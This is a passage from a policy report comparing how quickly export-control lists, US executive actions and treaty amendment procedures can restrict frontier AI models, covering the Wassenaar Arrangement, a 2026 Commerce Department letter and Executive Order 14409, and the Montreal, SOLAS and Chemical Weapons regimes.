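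None of this explains the second four years, when countries had agreed on the text and only US implementation remained, so consensus accounts for at most half of the delay. The separate national stage also did some good, because it gave American researchers a chance to stop a badly worded control before it applied to them, while their European colleagues were already working under it.

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that whether today's lists cover frontier models is open to interpretation. Software can fall under a general entry if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Technology counts only if it is "required" for the features that make the item sensitive. A general-purpose model that can write good exploits probably meets neither condition. A version adapted for security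 work, like GPT-5.4-Cyber, is a less clear case. Software in the public domain is generally exempt, which would exclude most open-weight models, however capable. Brockmann suggests new entries for specific sensitive uses such as facial recognition. These would be easier to write than an entry for a model whose most dangerous skill is a by-product of its general ability.

### What one hostile member can block

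Consensus works when members share a purpose, or at least don't object to one another's. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed new entries to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. In June 2026, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI called this arguably the most significant challenge to the export-control regimes. Brockmann and Héau report that Russia blocked American proposals on quantum technologies, though the evidence comes from a US official. In 2023, the Dutch trade minister said a proposal on chip-making equipment was unlikely to win consensus. The other members can't remove Russia, because the Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and Russia would have to agree to one.

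The veto has not stopped all revision. At the plenary of 3–4 December 2025, members updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. Clearer wording for a parachute entry does Russia little harm, whereas a new control on quantum computers would probably apply to its own purchases. Routine maintenance has therefore continued while several of the most important additions have failed. This pattern is bad for AI controls, because a frontier model would need a new entry.

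Delays have causes other than Russia. Evans noted that well before 2022, several states had vetoed every change in a given year to make an unrelated political point. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) records that COVID kept the plenary from meeting between 2019 and late 2022. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. The list depends on a few governments with large technical delegations, so it suffers if one of them loses interest. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, but no outcome statement had appeared by 5 December.

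### Wassenaar minus one

In early 2024, like-minded members began adopting the blocked controls on their own. In Junusova and Reinsch's timeline, France imposed controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors on 2 February, Britain followed on 11 March and Canada on 19 June. The United States acted on 6 September, the Netherlands and Japan within the next two days, and Norway on 3 October. People in the field call this "Wassenaar minus one", meaning the usual members without Russia.

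The American rule gave other countries a reason to adopt equivalent controls by making trade with the United States easier for those that did. It lets exporters send these countries certain controlled items without an individual licence. At the start, eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies it covered. The arrangement needed no treaty or plenary, and no country could veto it.

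This was quick partly because, when Russia blocked the entries, governments already had a fair idea of what their allies would accept. Bromley and Maletta point out that members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) at Wassenaar before they adopted them at home. The companies and governments that restricted AI models in the summer of 2026 had no comparable shared text to copy.

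National lists are less consistent than a common one. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the EU states that introduced their own, and warns that the lists may differ in language, legal form and coverage. Goods move freely within the EU, so an exporter could ship an item from a country that controls it to one that doesn't, and sell it abroad from there. Under EU law, the European Commission publishes the national lists, and any member state may then require a licence for items on another's list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). This is only a partial remedy, because a state may choose not to require one.

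A fuller remedy was to add the blocked items to the common EU list. EU law lets the Commission update that list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes, which seemed to rule out anything Russia had vetoed. But on 23 May 2025 all 27 member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though the Arrangement had not adopted them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) added the items on that basis. Parliament and the member states' Council then had two months to object, and the new list appeared on 14 November.

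The Commission had anticipated this step in a white paper of 24 January 2024, almost 22 months earlier. Russia had no vote throughout. Excluding a hostile member evidently makes agreement possible, but friendly states can still take nearly two years to settle on a common text. Countries acting alone were much faster, but their lists don't quite match.

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes how countries continued to adopt controls unilaterally in 2025, without any serious attempt to dismantle the old regimes. Junusova and Reinsch think creating a new regime would be impractical. Many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and European governments worry that China would see a new body as directed against it.

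### The case for a slow list

One reason to keep a shared list, despite its slowness, is that people can use it. A proposed entry needs a clear and objective specification, so an exporter can compare a product with the published parameters and a customs officer can check the result. By contrast, no other developer could work out from Anthropic's is-informed letter of June 2026 which of its own models would need a licence.

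Countries outside the membership also use the lists. György Molnár, the head of the secretariat, called them a global standard and a "public good" in his *General Debate Statement* (2026) to a conference on the arms trade. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls. China, which the members have not admitted, has copied some entries from the Wassenaar list into its own, including ones for drones.

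Consensus also makes the list hard for one government to abuse. Bromley and Maletta stress that the regimes' controls don't single out any country and are based on shared security reasons. They contrast this with recent national controls, such as those the Trump administration has used as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. China has imposed controls on critical minerals suddenly and sometimes withdrawn them as quickly, and it has targeted Japan after its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. Governments can impose such controls quickly, but companies and allies can't plan for them.

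This protection covers only the shared text, so it is useful mainly to countries and companies that can influence the text or at least read it. The list settles which items need a licence, but each government still decides who gets one, and can do so on political grounds. Any state can also add its own controls without consensus.

Some control lists don't shrink when they should. Governments that supply nuclear technology reviewed their lists between 2010 and 2013. They considered about 120 proposals, only a few of them for deletions, and approved 54. Evans reports that they preferred to keep items listed and deal with economic concerns when they issued licences. Wassenaar covers much more of ordinary trade, so its members hear more from companies that want an item removed. Many companies would want restrictions lifted on a frontier model that has fallen behind. This makes a permanent restriction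 less likely, but companies could press for its removal before defenders have finished their repairs.

Evans offers a practical test for any entry, which is whether its definition will stay usable for at least as long as the members need to change it. With a 20-month cycle and large frontier gains every three and a half months, a definition for AI would have to survive five or six gains. A definition based on a model's name or a fixed test score would not last that long. The 2017 exemptions would have a better chance, because reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it is the same activity whichever model found it.

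## What can one government impose without waiting for others?

A government acting without its allies can restrict a model within hours. The United States had two instruments for this in June 2026. The Commerce Department's is-informed letter of 12 June was a binding order to one company, Anthropic. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier, invites developers to submit models for review voluntarily. Lawyers dispute whether Commerce had the power to send the letter. That dispute also affects the voluntary scheme, because the prospect of another letter gives companies a reason to cooperate.

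### The legal basis of the letter

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and regulations based on it. BIS normally controls an item by adding it to a public list, but an is-informed letter is confidential. Lutnick's letter cited one provision of the statute and one of the regulations.

Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the Secretary of Commerce may impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, for example "by informing a person that a license is required for export". An is-informed letter fairly fits that description. But the power applies to technology that the government has identified through the regular interagency process required by the preceding subsection. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would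 affect American research and whether they would work. They must also provide a notice and comment period. Commerce can point to the word "interim", which suggests a stopgap, but Congress probably did not mean the stopgap to come before anyone had identified the technology.

15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) requires no such process. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) demand a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a further group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. BIS can also demand one if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach those countries' military-intelligence services, wherever they operate. The definition of end use is narrow, covering work such as developing, operating or repairing listed military items in support of an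 intelligence or reconnaissance unit of the armed forces. BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

Lutnick's letter went much further than that list of countries by covering every foreign person in the world. A Canadian programmer at Anthropic's offices needed a licence, just as a Russian intelligence officer would have. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to justify a worldwide requirement. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence unit can open an account through a front company in a friendly country, and that Anthropic had no reliable way to detect this. That is a reasonable argument for broad coverage, but Lutnick did not make it in the letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points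 out that he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions govern exports, so the letter also depends on whether a person who types a question into a model has received an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, even inside the United States, has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. Some of Anthropic's foreign employees may well have received technology this way because they worked directly with the model weights, while customers only get the model's replies.

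BIS's own guidance suggests that this is not an export. In a 2016 rule, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access to technology. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter was sent, and cloud companies had relied on them for years.

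Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone puts a very large number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce the capability, access looks more like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the finished program. This comparison is good but not decisive, since distillation may be much more practical for a well-funded laboratory. Even so, distillation is a better reason to control bulk querying than to control every foreigner who asks a single question.

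Another legal theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. Exploit code is the obvious candidate, since US rules already cover some technology for developing intrusion software. This theory avoids the problem with "release" because the answer plainly reaches the user. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to build. Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have meant only to address offensive outputs, not to claim jurisdiction over AI models in general. If so, a narrower letter would have been easier to defend.

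Other laws fit no better. Economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act already cover some cloud services sold to Russia, but the act exempts "informational materials" to protect the free exchange of information. The Commerce Department's export controls face the same limit, because the section of the 2018 statute that Lutnick cited forbids Commerce to control anything on the same list of exemptions. The Harvard Law Review essay, however, treats the exemption as a limit that the export rules lack. A court would still have to decide whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

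Under the published rules, the challengers have the better case on ordinary remote use. Commerce's position is stronger on access to the weights, and it might have been able to build a case around particular dangerous outputs.

### Why no court decided

No other department had to agree to the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Kessler's answer is consistent with the military-intelligence regulation but harder to reconcile with the statutory provision, which relies on an interagency process to identify the technology.

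Kessler also denied that Commerce had acted on a phone call, after a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. BIS may not have made that evaluation itself, since he said CAISI, another part of the department, handles assessments.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the export-control statute and the emergency-powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Legion dropped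 the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's own law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Continuing the lawsuit might not have produced a ruling. In an earlier export dispute, while an appeal was pending, the State Department ended its policy of refusing a company's licence applications. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, then dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. Its opinion was unpublished, so it is a modest precedent. Courts can make an exception to mootness for short-lived government actions that are likely to affect the same party again. But Legion would have had to show that it expected another shutdown, and the government could have answered that it had just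 settled the matter with Anthropic.

Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 30 July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress, so BIS did not yet have the new power.

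Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. The bill's Senate sponsors nearly agree. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, states that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. Commerce could reply that a bill may only confirm a power an agency already has.

The bill's supporters mainly had in mind Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, criticises the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for that purpose. The Senate version might not cover a company that sells only its own model's answers. Under either version, Commerce would still have to show that the model itself is a controlled item.

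### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, avoids these questions by relying on consent. It gave officials 60 days to set up the scheme in section 3.

They first had to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, makes that designation after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn how its model scored.

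A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government then select those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. A separate part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The first partner lists were likely to miss organisations like these.

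The 30 days cover only the government's own review of the model. The order sets no time limit on the partner-only stage that follows and no deadline for officials to approve a wider release, so a company could meet every term and still not know when it could sell the model to the public.

The White House's main evidence that the scheme is voluntary is section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This stops officials from using section 3 as a source of licensing power, but not from using another law. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have, so Commerce could impose an export licence ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court.

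### The framework nobody outside has read

The administration announced that it had met its deadline. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement.

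Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people who attended or heard about that meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could open it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so a late objection could disrupt a launch.

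It is unclear how this definition relates to the executive order's. The order relies on a measured threshold of cyber skill, while the reported framework relies on terms that two officials could easily apply differently. The classified benchmark may make these terms more precise, but companies apparently did not find it enough. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that in September sources were still unsure how to approach the government, who would review a model and what counted as covered. One source summed up the definition as the government telling industry, "you know what I mean". The White House answered that it was still working with companies on implementation.

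The framework leaves out open-weight models. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed this to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), and Axios reported that the framework includes an explicit clause that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The exemption makes some practical sense because many of the best open models are Chinese. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that".

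The exemption for open models still limits what the framework can do. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so restricting a closed model for longer than that may protect very little. The exemption also gives developers a reason to release their weights and avoid review, even though they could then no longer cut off a dangerous user. Few leading companies would give away their most valuable product, so this incentive is probably weak for now.

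The administration had not published the framework by early December, although it is not classified. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for the framework's release in September. It was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

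### Is the scheme really voluntary?

The White House says that companies choose whether to take part and need nobody's permission to release a model. The text of the order supports this, and so does some of the companies' conduct. Three of them helped shape the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic even wants a law that makes testing mandatory. A company with that view may submit its models willingly.

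Critics think the order's wording does not matter. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime on 26 June, the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its sharper criticism was that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a licence, and that the administration did not seem to know what safety standards would satisfy it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that the White House was running a system of soft compliance. In her view, once officials decide that a model threatens national security, its developer cannot realistically refuse.

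Kessler's testimony is better evidence for the critics than any of these opinions. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Because Kessler controls those tools, this reply in effect attached a penalty to not participating.

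The scheme still differs from a licensing system in some respects. Under a licensing law, an applicant can normally read the conditions, and releasing a model without a licence is an offence in itself. Here a developer may lawfully release a model without asking, but then has to guess whether Commerce will respond. No public case shows what would happen, because the companies that officials have approached have cooperated. But the June shutdown has left developers of closed frontier models little practical choice about asking first, although doing so is formally voluntary.

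The strength of the threat depends on the law behind it. If a court had ruled that remote access is not an export, a developer could have refused a request like the one OpenAI received with much less to fear. Legion's case came closest to producing such a ruling. The government's power may not survive a legal challenge, but companies have good commercial reasons not to bring one.

### What speed costs

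According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the June letter, and its customers had no notice. This may be right in a real emergency, since a warning would give attackers time to use the model before losing access. But notice also gives people outside the government a chance to catch mistakes, as they did with the intrusion-software rule in 2015, and they had no such chance in June.

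The need for speed is a much weaker excuse for withholding reasons. Commerce could have sent its order at once and explained the technical concern to Anthropic a few days later. There is a fair case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold. But Protect Democracy asked only for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for granting access, not for the benchmark or the threshold. Without this information, even a firm that is granted access cannot predict whether it will qualify for the next model.

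An appeal is useful here only if it is quick. The June controls ended before a judge could rule, and the executive order gives companies no enforceable rights. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Some Republicans also had doubts. Keith Self asked whether Congress should look at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, and Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Requiring an official outside BIS to confirm or cancel an emergency order within, say, a week would not have delayed the June letter.

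Allies had no say, although the statute Lutnick cited requires the Secretary of State to propose any technology identified under it to the relevant multilateral regimes. If a regime has not listed the technology within three years, the responsible agency head may decide whether national security still justifies unilateral controls. Congress evidently accepted that the United States might act first and expected it to ask its allies afterwards. But at the recent pace, three years would allow for about ten large frontier gains, so allies could be debating a model that is no longer in use.

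In practice, the June letter treated citizens of allied countries like those of any other foreign country. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, and in October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with a foreign government. When Washington imposed controls on quantum and chip technology in 2024 without Russia's consent, it offered easier trade to countries that adopted matching rules. It has made no comparable public offer for frontier models, so allies have little reason to copy a restriction whose terms they cannot read.

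## How do treaties change their own rules, and are they faster than control lists?

A treaty can legally bind a group of countries to one rule, which neither a Wassenaar list nor an American letter to a single company can do. But a treaty is usually even harder to change than a control list. The drafters of some treaties expected this and added a faster procedure for the parts most likely to go out of date. The treaties on the ozone layer, ship safety and chemical weapons each have one.

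### Why ordinary amendment is slow

After diplomats agree on an amendment, each government usually has to ratify it, or formally accept the new text, before the amendment binds it. Many governments have to pass a law before they can ratify. According to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, ratification dates from a time of slow communications, when it let a state check that its envoy had not exceeded instructions. Today it mainly gives governments time to legislate.

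The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets minimum standards for building, equipping and operating merchant ships, shows how slowly a treaty can change. Governments adopted the first version in 1914 in response to the Titanic disaster. Under the 1960 version, an amendment needed acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. As more countries joined, that came to mean more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to enter into force. The parties adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none took effect under that version. In 1974 governments put them all into a new convention. According to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, it entered into force on 25 May 1980, about fourteen years after the parties adopted the first of those amendments.

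More recent amendments have taken effect faster. On 15 October 2016, in Kigali, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in cooling equipment. The amendment took effect a little over 26 months later, on 1 January 2019. By then 65 countries had ratified it, according to IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019). Any other party is bound only from 90 days after it ratifies, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016), so parties to the same treaty can have different obligations for years.

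The Chemical Weapons Convention makes ordinary amendment even harder. A single vote against an amendment defeats it. Even without opposition, the amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it, so one slow parliament can delay it for everyone.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume. Article 2(9) lets the parties change those limits through an "adjustment", which nobody has to ratify. They base it on regular scientific, technical and economic assessments. The secretariat sends out the proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it, and the parties have to try for consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include majorities of both the developing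 countries and the other countries voting. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN sends formal notice.

The parties last did this in Quito on 5–9 November 2018. They allowed hydrochlorofluorocarbons, an older family of coolants, to stay in use for a few purposes, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. The UN gave notice on 21 December and the change took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). That was just over seven months after the meeting, compared with 26 months for Kigali.

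Earlier adjustments took about as long. The parties adopted one set in London on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They adopted another in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Some of the delay came from sending the official notice, which the treaty requires "forthwith" but which the UN took about two months to send after Vienna and six weeks after Quito.

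The treaty already contains a timetable of cuts, so blocking an adjustment does not always keep the limits where they are. For developed countries, the limit on the main chlorofluorocarbons fell to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and some production for developing countries. Once a timetable is in the text, a country that opposes the next cut has to win a vote to stop it.

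The fast procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Under Article 2(10), adding a new one requires an ordinary amendment. Hydrofluorocarbons were not on the lists, so the parties needed the Kigali Amendment and 65 ratifications to control them.

### Tacit acceptance in the shipping convention

The 1974 SOLAS convention reversed the old rule by adopting tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough governments object. Article VIII, as reproduced in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* (2004), lets any party propose an amendment, which IMO circulates at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment if at least a third of all parties are present. The parties then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a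 shorter period of at least one year. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline and binds every party that did not object in time.

A government that objects can stay out of the change, but the other parties then no longer have to recognise its ships' safety certificates on the points the amendment covers, which could cause those ships trouble in foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if the committee agrees, and its certificates stay valid.

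IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. A set that the parties adopted on 20 May 2004 took slightly longer, entering into force on 1 July 2006. This is slower than an ozone adjustment, but under the 1960 convention the same amendments might never have taken effect.

### The chemical schedules after Salisbury

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to use it to harm people or animals. An annex lists chemicals in three groups, called schedules, so that governments know what they must declare and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) know what to check.

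Under *Article XV Amendments*, any state can propose a change to the schedules. The OPCW's director-general evaluates the proposal within 60 days, and its Executive Council, a rotating group of members, makes a recommendation within 90 days. The states then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands, and an approved change binds all members 180 days after the director-general announces it. An unopposed proposal should take about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the next annual conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus.

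Nobody used this procedure for more than twenty years after the convention took effect in April 1997. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that were not on the schedules. Britain accused Russia, which denied it.

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that several delegations called for changes to the schedules in April 2018, and Russia asked the director-general to draft one. They had not fully understood that a member state had to submit a formal proposal before the amendment process could begin. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack.

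The Council endorsed their proposal on 14 January 2019, exactly 90 days later. Russia distanced itself from the decision but did not block it. It had also submitted a rival package of five additions, which the Council voted down in February, largely because one did not meet the criteria for listing. On 9 April, shortly before the 90 days for objections ran out, Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package. Both proposals went to the annual conference in November.

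Russia dropped the disputed item, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Russia changed its position after the other states accepted its additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The new schedule took effect on 7 June 2020, as OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) confirms. That was 600 days after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months.

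The members at least shared a deadline of 7 June. Australia amended its regulations in time, according to ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, a notice from the country's safeguards office. This was easy because the office found that no one in Australia had an interest in making or using the chemicals. A country with a large industry to consult might have struggled to meet the deadline.

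The new schedule soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok, which combined features of several newly listed chemicals but matched none of the entries. The drafters had tried to prevent such gaps, and Kelle estimates that the joint proposal covered about 300 billion possible molecules, even without counting some variants. The general ban still covered the new agent, because the schedules state that they do not define chemical weapons.

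### What the treaties have in common

All three treaties separate the parts meant to last from the parts expected to need updating. The main text contains the treaty's purpose, the members' general duties and the voting rules. Technical details, such as limits, lists and construction standards, can change through the faster procedure.

They also restricted what that procedure can change. Members of the chemical convention can use it only for administrative or technical matters, not for the definitions that govern challenge inspections, which one member demands of another. In SOLAS, changes to the articles and to the first chapter of the annex, which covers surveys and certificates, still need explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. A government can therefore accept a fast procedure without worrying that a committee will use it to rewrite the treaty's basic terms.

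The table compares these procedures with ordinary amendment and with the Wassenaar control list.

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who can block | Time to agreement | Time from agreement to force | Does it bind? | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment (Kigali) | Any party | Any country can stay out by not ratifying | No fixed limit | 26 months | Only countries that ratify | Old text stays |
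| Montreal adjustment | Any party | More than a third of voters, or half of either group of countries | At least 6 months' notice | 7 to 8 months | All parties | Existing limits and scheduled cuts continue |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Any party | More than a third of voters; later, more than a third of parties or half of world tonnage | At least 6 months' notice | Usually 18 to 24 months | All parties except objectors | Once adopted, the change takes effect |
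| Chemical schedules | Any party | One state can force a conference decision; more than a third of voters can then block | About 6 months unopposed; 13 months in 2018–19 | About 6 months | All parties | The Council's recommendation stands |
| Wassenaar control list | Any member | Any member | About 9 months unopposed | From over 5 to over 11 months in recent US and EU cases | Politically, not legally | Old list stays |

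The treaties' fast procedures are much quicker than ordinary amendment but barely quicker than updating a control list. The contested change to the chemical schedules took about 20 months from proposal to entry into force, and an unopposed Wassenaar entry took about as long to reach EU law. SOLAS is slower than both. The treaties' main advantages are that every member faces the same legal deadline and that one hostile government can't block a change permanently. Russia delayed the change to the chemical schedules by eight months, whereas it has blocked new Wassenaar entries since 2022.

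### How far models advance in the meantime

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the recent growth in AI time horizons at about tenfold a year, which is one doubling every 3.6 months. METR reported the same doubling time in November 2026. If a procedure takes *t* months, the horizon grows over that time by a factor of

2^(t/3.6).

Twelve months is enough time for 3.3 doublings, or about a tenfold rise, and 36 months is enough for ten, or about a thousandfold rise. One frontier release every 49 days amounts to about seven releases in a year and about 22 in three years.

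| Procedure | Months from proposal to force | Rise in time horizon | Frontier releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules, unopposed | 12 | 10-fold | 7 |
| Montreal adjustment, Quito | At least 13 | 12-fold | 8 |
| Chemical schedules, 2018–20 | 20 | 45-fold | 12 |
| Wassenaar entry, into EU law | 20 | 47-fold | 12 |
| SOLAS amendments, 2004 | At least 31 | 400-fold | 19 |
| Wassenaar agreement on a new technology, slow case | 36 | 1,000-fold | 22 |

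These figures extrapolate a trend, and the longer-range ones depend heavily on that trend continuing. The essay that reported tenfold growth predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates one doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. At that slower pace, the rise over three years would be about 48-fold instead of a thousandfold.

The choice of scale also affects how dramatic the same three years of progress sound. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Epoch AI describes a gap of 8 points as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Three years at the current rate would add 42 points, or about five steps of that size, which sounds much less dramatic than "a thousandfold".

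On either scale, a definition of which models to restrict could be badly out of date before it took effect. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months, which is shorter than even the final six-month wait before an ozone adjustment or a chemical change takes effect.

### What could work for AI access

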